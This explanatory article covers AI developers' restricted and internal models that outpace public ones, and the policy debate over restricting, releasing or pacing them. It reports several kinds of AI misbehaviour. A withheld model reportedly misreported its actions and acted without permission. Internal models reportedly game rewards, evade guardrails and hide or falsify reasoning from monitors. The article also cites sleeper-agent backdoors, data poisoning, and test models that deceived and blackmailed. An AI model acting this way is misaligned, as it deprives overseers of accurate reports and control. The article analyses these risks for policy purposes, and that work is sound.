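# Specialised and restricted AI models that exceed publicly available systems

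## Why a developer may hold a stronger model than the one it sells

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic often hold models that are stronger, overall or in some field, than the ones they sell to the public. Some are waiting for release, some go only to vetted customers, and some may never leave the company. In November 2026 the news site Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of discussions inside the two firms. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of that reporting, employees described upcoming models that surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and thought some of them might never reach the public. These claims are hard to check because the people making them work for the companies that control the models.

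A public model is one that anyone can use, free or paid, without vetting. A restricted model is available outside the developer only to approved organisations or people, and an internal model runs only inside the company that trained it. A specialised model has had extra training for one field, such as protein design, and can be public, restricted or internal. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the strongest non-public model and the strongest public model on the same task with the same resources. The resources must match because a developer can also get better results from an ordinary model by using more computing power.

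### How a model is made

In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki summarises model development in three steps: build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model on a huge unstructured dataset, then draw out the model's latent abilities by prompting, finetuning or reinforcement learning.

Pretraining consists of prediction. The computer feeds the model text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Errors lead to small adjustments of the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. Developers track progress with the log-perplexity, the average surprise of the model on text that they kept out of its training:

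L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Pachocki puts the loss of GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT) at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model with which OpenAI began to get groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. A lower loss is better. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model. OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, so the numbers can't be compared directly with another company's.

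Pretraining produces a base model, which developers rarely sell as it is. They finetune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Protein sequences would push the model towards biology, for example, and security reports would push it towards security. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well because software can often check the answer. Developers also use it to teach models to reason at length before they answer.

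A stronger variant can therefore arise during pretraining or afterwards, and OpenAI's history has examples of both. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. He then sees a large step in pretraining up to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to the next internal model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

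Developers usually add safeguards last. These include refusal training, which changes the weights, and filters and monitors, which run as separate software around the model. A developer can switch off the filters and monitors for one customer and leave them on for another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, bars the company from deploying a model at the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each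 step.

Capability also depends on inference compute, the computing power spent while a model works on a task rather than while it is trained. More of it allows longer reasoning, repeated attempts, or many copies of the model working in parallel as agents (programs that take actions such as running code). Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty tries. The real gain is usually smaller because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons. A person or program must also pick out the correct answer, which is easy with a formal proof and hard with a drug candidate.

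### Five sources of a gap

A developer can come to hold something stronger than its public product in five ways.

1. It has finished a model and not yet released it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 it was also holding a model with gold-medal skill at olympiad mathematics whose release was still months off, as Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, pointed out.
2. It has given a model extra training in one field. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol for security work, and it has made GPT-4b micro and GPT-Rosalind for research on proteins and drugs.
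3. It spends more inference compute, or runs many agents at once. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).
4. It runs the same weights with fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes its restricted Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.
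5. It withholds a model and plans no release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

A developer may temporarily hold a stronger model than it sells because it has not yet released that model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review between each: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. The release lag is the time from the first known use of a model inside the company to the public release of that model or one as strong. Measuring it requires the date of first internal use, which companies have less reason to publish than the release date. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. *Internal Deployment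 in the AI Act* (2025) adds three later cases in which staff apparently had the model before the public did: GPT-5.5 at OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at Anthropic. Each of these gaps closed when the model was released, though by then the developer may well have been running a successor.

Measuring what specialised training adds requires comparing the specialised model with the best general model and separating skill from willingness. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for one such comparison. On a test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, even in a version for approved defenders. That result reflects Astra's safeguards and does not measure its ability. On a test of finding weaknesses in websites, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws and Astra found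 32%. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, so some of the advantage seems to be skill.

When a developer's advantage comes from using more inference compute, a customer with enough money can in principle match it by running a public model for longer or in more copies. In practice, developers also cap how much any one customer may use. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay about access for outside safety researchers, lists high prices and rate limits as one barrier, and its author expects that philanthropic funders could cover the bills if developers charged no markup. Judging this kind of gap requires knowing what each run cost. In the Linux kernel work, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and the older GPT-5.6 Sol for 166 on the same testing system. The shared system makes this a better comparison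 than most, but the ratio of almost six to one means less if the two runs cost different amounts.

A developer can choose to put different safeguards on the same weights, and can reverse that choice overnight. The clean way to test their effect is to run one model with the filters on and then off. People disagree about how much safeguards affect ordinary work. The access essay included a guess that they would make little difference, because its author had not heard safety researchers complain of refusals. Several people doing such research replied in the comments that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 or Fable had blocked legitimate work.

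A withheld model is harder to study than any of these, because outsiders cannot get access by waiting or paying. They have to rely on the developer's statements, leaks, and outputs that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. OpenAI gave an unusually specific explanation for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). She told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and that it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission (interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so withholding a model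 does not necessarily keep its level of ability from the public for long.

A company could also withhold its strongest model permanently while appearing to do business as usual. It can train a large model, keep it, and sell a smaller one trained on the large model's output, a technique called distillation. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted this, partly because the large model is uneconomic to serve and partly because rivals could distil it themselves. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Others said that the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting would work against keeping models internal. These were forecasts from a small sample.

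Actual products combine several sources of advantage. GPT-6 Cyber has extra training, fewer refusals and, in the kernel project, a seven-figure budget, so a single headline number for it reflects the effects of all three.

### Levels of access

The most restricted models are available only to the developer's own staff, and even then a company may limit its best model to a few teams. Some writers define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and counts any model the company uses for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Under the exclusive definition, GPT-5.5 stopped counting as internally deployed when it went on public sale, although its developer may still use it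 to write code. The broader definition is more useful because it covers a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not it has released the model.

The developer next gives access to named partners, which it picks one by one. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, it said that security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were already using it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, another account of the Axios reporting, describes a broader version of this idea that is under consideration, in which customers would have access to the strongest systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications.

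Trusted access replaces the hand-picked list with an application process. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for security work. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models for jobs such as code review and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

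Sometimes a government also has a say. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers "in collaboration with the U.S. government". Commenters on the access essay believed that outsiders might now need official approval to use any non-public model from a leading American developer, which would be a new requirement. Their view is informed, but it doesn't establish what the rules are.

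The public gets models with the full set of safeguards. A single model can be offered at several levels of access at once. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra broadly without making all of its cyber capabilities equally accessible. The widest level is open weights, where anyone can download the model's weights. Users can then run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

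### What the dispute turns on

Most of the disagreement is about facts, starting with the size of the gap between internal and public models. Employees describe a large gap, and the main evidence for it is the developers' own test scores. How long the gap lasts is just as uncertain. The access essay offers a guess that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and adds that a constant lag becomes more serious if progress speeds up. Under steady exponential growth, a three-month delay always leaves insiders ahead by the same ratio, but if the growth rate rises, so does the ratio.

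When a developer releases a model publicly, it normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that nobody outside the developers knew whether internal models went through the same assessment, and speculated that they might run with fewer safety constraints. OpenAI now says that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, which partly addresses the concern but relies on the company's own account. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

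It is also unclear whether limits on access reduce misuse. They keep a strong tool from some attackers, but security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The net effect of the limits depends on how good those open models are.

Finally, AI law has developed around products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use deserves at least as much attention, because a company that uses its best model to speed up AI research is deciding what the public will use later, and when. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, does target the loss of human control over models used internally. But where rules exempt "research" and regulate "deployment", an unreleased model that does a company's daily work can count as either.

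## Four views on keeping strong models from the public

Madison Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which are far ahead of the public ones. They also said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

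Her sources gave two technical reasons for the alarm. First, in reinforcement learning, a more capable model finds more ways to get a high score without doing the task properly, including ways around its safety guardrails. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models show less of it than older ones did, and that some hide it or produce a misleading version for the monitors.

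All of these claims, and the charge that executives may put profit before safety, come from unnamed people. Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and two dozen people are a small sample of the staff. Mills also cites public evidence: unreleased models helped produce mathematical proofs and took part in the hack of the AI company Hugging Face. This makes it hard to doubt that strong unreleased models exist, but it doesn't show how far ahead of the public models they are or how many employees want them kept from the public.

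In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies expressed a milder version of this worry in an open letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, in case that becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for any model to be withheld from the public. The letter is good evidence that concern is widespread, but it doesn't confirm what Axios reported about particular models.

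OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the quoted answers, neither spokesperson addressed how much stronger the unreleased models are.

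Some of Mills's sources favour the compromise of offering the strongest models only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical products. A mathematics product, for instance, might accept a problem and return a proof without giving the customer an open-ended assistant. This would limit what customers can do with a model but not how the company itself uses it, and Business Today notes that researchers see risks in the company's use too.

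Some people would restrict strong models to vetted users, while others would make companies release them. A third group wants either rules for what happens inside the companies or an end to training. Sceptics doubt that restricted models are much stronger than public ones.

### Restricting strong models to vetted users

The companies' stated reasons for holding models back concern either what customers might do or what the model itself might do. Misuse by customers was the concern when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, saying that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous. By late November the company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests, improved. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic,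 reports both decisions, and a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, confirms the later pause. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model itself acted without permission. Vetting customers helps with misuse, but it does not prevent a model from ignoring a vetted customer's instructions.

The case for restriction is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the danger comes from the user and defenders can use a head start. Acharya and Delaney call the period between a capability first appearing inside a developer and its public release an "adaptation buffer". During this period, a security firm with early access can find the flaws in a widely used program and get them fixed before attackers have an equally good tool. The buffer works only if the fixes reach users in time. This may take days for a browser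 that updates itself, but old industrial equipment may never be fixed.

Restriction may also preserve a country's lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", or following closely behind American developers. Drafting includes distilling American models and copying proven methods. Suppose it saves Chinese developers about six months. If American companies delay each release by six more months, Chinese developers lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, while American companies keep improving their own systems. On that reasoning, the real lead stays the same or grows.

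The estimate is rough, since nobody can observe how fast China would progress without American models to follow. Theft, published research and gossip among engineers would also continue regardless of release dates. Still, the argument is an answer to the common worry that holding models back simply gives China the lead.

Restricting a model costs the developer money, which gives some reason to take its explanation seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that holding back the Mythos models "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No one outside the company has tested this estimate.

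Critics of restriction can point out that one company's caution delays public access only until a competitor releases a comparable model. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's own view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of model performance. Anthropic's vetting offers no protection against a comparable model that anyone can download. A defender of restriction could reply that a few months are enough to repair the most important flaws, and that withholding American models would slow the open-weight ones too. That reply is reasonable, but the length of the head start remains unclear, because one index score is weak evidence that two models are equally good at writing attacks.

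A deeper objection is that while customers wait, the company's employees can use the withheld model every day, including to work on its successor.

### Releasing models before they build their successors

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, based a proposal on this objection. He offered the proposal as an amendment to a plan by Amodei, which is described first.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a general power to pace the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".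 He argues that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are large, and that careful developers can build it safely.

The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei distinguishes using AI as an assistant from the full form, in which a model would create its successor without human involvement. He thinks current models can't do this but may be able to soon. Under his proposal, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes it, a developer that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. This would give humans time to study the new model before it began to shape the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could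 extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei describes as an experiment. Under either version, the company could use a model for AI research after the wait ended without ever releasing it to the public.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published on 2 December, Patel (2026) proposes barring a developer from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using it for at least 90 days. The main difference from Amodei's proposal is when the waiting period starts. Amodei would permit a model's use in capability research 60 or 90 days after its training finishes, while Patel would permit it 90 days after the model's release. Under Patel's proposal, a developer could therefore never use an unreleased model for this research.

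By Amodei's account, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A 60-to-90-day wait starting in February would have ended in April or May. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. If a regulator had counted that as the public release, Patel's wait would have ended in early September. A company facing such a rule might have released the model sooner.

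Patel thinks companies should take the time after training a model to make it honest and to build filters against weapons and cyberattacks before releasing it. He would also accept public models that refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for their own self-improvement in the meantime. For example, he thinks Anthropic should be free to use Mythos for AI research only if Fable is also in public use.

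His central reason is that building a successor is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model. A company that doesn't trust a model's alignment (its tendency to do what its developers intend) or its own monitoring enough to offer the model to the public should trust them even less in the data centre where it builds the next model. A group of misbehaving agents there could poison the training data of future models or leave weaknesses in the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain those models. The successor would have all the current model's dangerous abilities plus new ones.

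He also argues that the problems a company must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with self-improvement. If its monitors can't catch a customer trying to make a biological weapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of agents sabotaging a training run. A release requirement would therefore only require work that a careful company would have to do anyway.

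Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless a rule prevents it. As progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger difference in ability, and he thinks the delay itself will grow. Releasing a model requires filters, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training in tasks that AI research doesn't need, such as making slides. All this tedious work takes effort away from the next model. Releases may also become unpopular. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from automating some office jobs from start to finish, though he notes that this effect hasn't appeared in the data yet. If each release seemed to threaten another group of workers, a company might prefer to improve its models in private.

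Meanwhile, companies would have less incentive to sell access, because reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first would be worth more than current sales. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use makes up about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, reported second-hand. If they are about right, they show how much Anthropic values AI for its own work, but not whether its staff use better models than the ones it sells.

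From the rule itself Patel expects four benefits:

- Developers could improve alignment over successive releases, because millions of users run into faults that a company's own tests miss.
- The public and governments would see what the technology can do before the next model arrives.
- The leading company would be less able to build up a private advantage and the power that comes with it.
- Race dynamics would ease. Jacob Brinton, who made a similar proposal on the forum LessWrong on the day of the Axios report, argues that a long gap between internal use and release heats up the race unnecessarily.

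In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting companies use models for internal research and development as soon as the models are publicly released, but not before. He thinks the companies would keep most of their revenue and the United States would keep its lead over China.

AdamYedidia, whom Patel's essay largely persuaded, was not convinced that a public period without incidents would prove much. Customers mostly ask for help with ordinary work and do not give a model control of a training cluster. If the public version also refuses AI research, 90 days of public use will reveal little about how the internal version behaves when doing it. Patel's rule can still hold if the public period is a minimum requirement rather than proof of safety.

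The stronger objection is that misuse and misalignment are different problems. A company might trust fifty known researchers with an obedient model but have good reason to keep it from strangers who would try thousands of prompts to extract a recipe for a weapon, just as a licensed laboratory may handle a pathogen that nobody should sell. Patel would reply that both cases depend on monitoring, and that an AI working on its successor needs the better monitoring. He seems right about models that deceive their monitors or break out of their test environments, the faults that Mills's sources describe. His argument is weaker for a model whose only fault is that it can give users dangerous information about biology.

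The rule would also give foreign developers more recent models to learn from, if ChinaTalk's account of drafting is right. Training the models to refuse AI research wouldn't prevent this, because a rival can distil a model from its answers to ordinary questions. American companies' lead might well be smaller than under a policy of long delays, though Patel could reply that they would still be up to 90 days further along with each release.

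### Governing internal use, or stopping

Both restriction and release concern who gets to use a finished model. Acharya and Delaney argued in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) that the greatest risks arise earlier, while a model is still inside the company, because it is then most valuable to thieves and least visible to governments. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also presents the work on its site.

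A rival state can imitate a model once it is public, but to draw level it has to steal the internal model. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from protection against amateur hackers (level 1) to protection against the most capable attackers in the world (level 5). Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with" level 2. Acharya and Delaney also cite a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the company xAI in July 2025. Both incidents suggest that ordinary carelessness is enough to expose a developer, though neither involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

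Their other security concern is that an attacker could sabotage a model while engineers are still changing it often. Researchers showed in 2024 that a "sleeper agent" model could pass safety tests and then misbehave on a particular trigger. A 2023 study found that as few as 100 poisoned examples in the training data could manipulate a model's output. Models can also misbehave without an attacker. Acharya and Delaney mention systems that exploited bugs or technically completed a task while defeating its purpose. They also mention tests by Anthropic in which all 16 models from several developers engaged in deception, and even blackmail, when it served their goals.

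Much of this evidence comes from artificial tests or from models that were already public. In this argument, it is relevant to internal models because a flaw can pass from one generation to the next when a company uses AI to write its code, generate its training data and score its next model. Someone who stole such a model would gain an automated researcher as well as a chatbot, and a saboteur could corrupt future models. The company would also have more reason to keep the model private, since selling it would help competitors do research, and outsiders would then have the least opportunity to scrutinise the systems that most need it.

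Acharya and Delaney don't expect companies to solve this by themselves. The strictest security costs more than one company can easily pay and slows its research. Some improvements, such as repairing open-source software, help competitors as much as the company that pays for them. And a company that waits for a serious breach before it invests will then need years to build good security. They ask the US government to require information about the most capable internal models, to extend its voluntary testing to earlier stages of development, and to share its knowledge of foreign attackers.

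Others have since designed more specific controls. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each new version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weights, so the auditor can later verify, without holding a copy of the model, that the developer tested and used the same version. For a fixed period after filing, which might start at ten days and rise to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The developer could continue training during this period, and the auditor could authorise early use in an emergency.

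The proposals differ mainly in what starts the clock and what the company may not do before it runs out:

| Proposal | Clock starts | Wait | Barred in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | End of training | 14 days | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei | End of training | 60 to 90 days, extendable | Advancing the next frontier models |
| Patel | Public release | At least 90 days | Building a successor |
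| Brinton | Public release | None after release | Internal research and development |
| annawang | Filing of the hash | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |

Amodei's safety exemption creates a difficulty that annawang's broader ban mostly avoids. A researcher who uses a model to find faults in its training may produce a method that also makes the next model stronger. Somebody then has to decide whether the research was safety work, and Anthropic's present rule leaves that decision to Anthropic.

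A wait of this length may also achieve little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The simulated delay is short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which in this simulation is only slightly worse than the new one. If each new model were a large step up, the same wait would slow the company more. Amodei could also answer that an agency may lengthen the wait and that he proposes four other measures, including a power for regulators to block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

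Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of those measures but doubts that they would constrain developers effectively. He thinks a determined developer could game a risk report, and the companies have not given their outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Advocates of internal rules could respond that a filed hash and a dated log are harder to game than a written report. An auditor could compare them with the company's computing records if the law gave the auditor access.

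Some people think rules of this kind don't go far enough. One is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the system midway, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

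Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent version, a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Some of Mills's sources also want the companies to stop training new models.

Amodei makes the usual objection to a halt, that if America stopped, authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. Supporters of a halt can respond with ChinaTalk's estimate that half of Chinese developers' apparent closeness to American ones depends on American models and methods. If so, an American slowdown would slow them too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. That supports a slowdown more than a permanent ban, because Chinese developers would eventually build more powerful models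 even without American work to follow. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if every country joined, and asks him to say so plainly.

### Doubting the gap

Some observers think that people on all sides of this debate trust the companies' claims too readily. Their best argument is that competition gives a company little reason to leave a much better product unsold. Rodriguez (2026), although she wants a slowdown herself, describes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* how each week that a company holds a model back, a rival can release a better one and take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

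The autumn's releases fit the argument. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In early December, in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, yet he kept using Opus 5.5 for most purposes because he found the newer model smarter but less useful. So a company may hold back a higher-scoring model simply because customers wouldn't like it much.

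Part of the apparent gap may also come from a difference in budgets. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) commentary on the Axios report, compares a 36-hour research run inside a company with 36 hours on a fully used $200-a-month subscription. The company's run uses about 31 million tokens, worth about $1,250 at the highest list prices, while the subscriber gets about 3 million, worth about $125. An employee who sees ten times as much computing power applied to a problem could easily attribute to the model results that came from the larger budget. The comparison illustrates this possibility but doesn't show how much of any real result the extra computing power explains.

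The sceptics also question whether outsiders can verify a lab's claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay on a programmer's personal blog, discusses Anthropic's announcement that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. After the listing, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as an example of responsible pacing. The blogger believes that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but doubts that the delay deserved praise.

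A company could have commercial motives for claiming to hold a frightening secret. The claim can make it look technically ahead to investors, and it supports regulation that might slow competitors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but as the blogger concedes, an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, so index funds had to buy it whatever Amodei wrote. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

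Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to internal information. In November, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Brinton reads METR's chart as showing that internal models were consistently ahead of public ones from late February to late September. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

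Those findings make it hard to maintain that there is no gap. The competition argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a company gains more by selling a model than by using it. Acharya and Delaney argue the opposite for models that speed up research, since selling one helps the company's rivals. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that the gap is real but short, and that much of what looks like secret ability is computing power. They can also argue that the companies should carry the burden of proof. OpenAI and Anthropic could run their internal and public models on the same tasks with the same budget and let an outsider publish the results.

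### Where the facts would settle the argument

The size of the gap at equal cost matters to all four views. If the gap is only a few weeks of ordinary progress, restriction gives defenders little time and Patel's rule would change little. If it is large and growing, as Mills's sources believe, the case for controlling internal use is much stronger.

Patel and the advocates of restriction also disagree about whether the same monitoring would catch both a malicious customer and a disobedient model. Experiments could test this. If the same tools do both, a company that can't serve the public safely shouldn't automate its research. If each problem needs different tools, a company can combine vetted access with strict internal controls.

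Waiting periods depend on how much a new model speeds up research compared with the one before it. METR's estimate suggests that AI as a whole has a substantial effect, while Gould and Bostock assume in their simulation that consecutive models differ only slightly; both could be correct. The effect of American delays on China depends on how much Chinese developers learn from public models and how much they get by other means. Every proposal except voluntary restraint needs someone outside the company who can establish which model did which work and when.

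## Mathematics results from unreleased models

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so mathematics offers the best public evidence that developers hold stronger models than they sell. But a correct proof alone doesn't show how much stronger those models are. Measuring that requires a public model's attempt at the same problem with the same resources, which developers have rarely published.

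### From the Olympiad to an open conjecture

In July 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental model the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The model solved five and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI's researchers said the model used no tools and had no special training for the contest. Three former contestants graded the answers in place of the official graders, according to the blog post *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power the model used.

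Google DeepMind's system, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, got the same score. On 1 August 2025, Google began selling subscribers a faster version, which reached only bronze level on the same problems in the company's own tests. Google gave the competition version, which took hours on a problem, to a small group of mathematicians. This is a rare case of a developer testing a restricted and a public version of a system on the same task. Because the public version spent less time on each problem, part of the difference between its bronze and the competition version's gold comes from inference compute.

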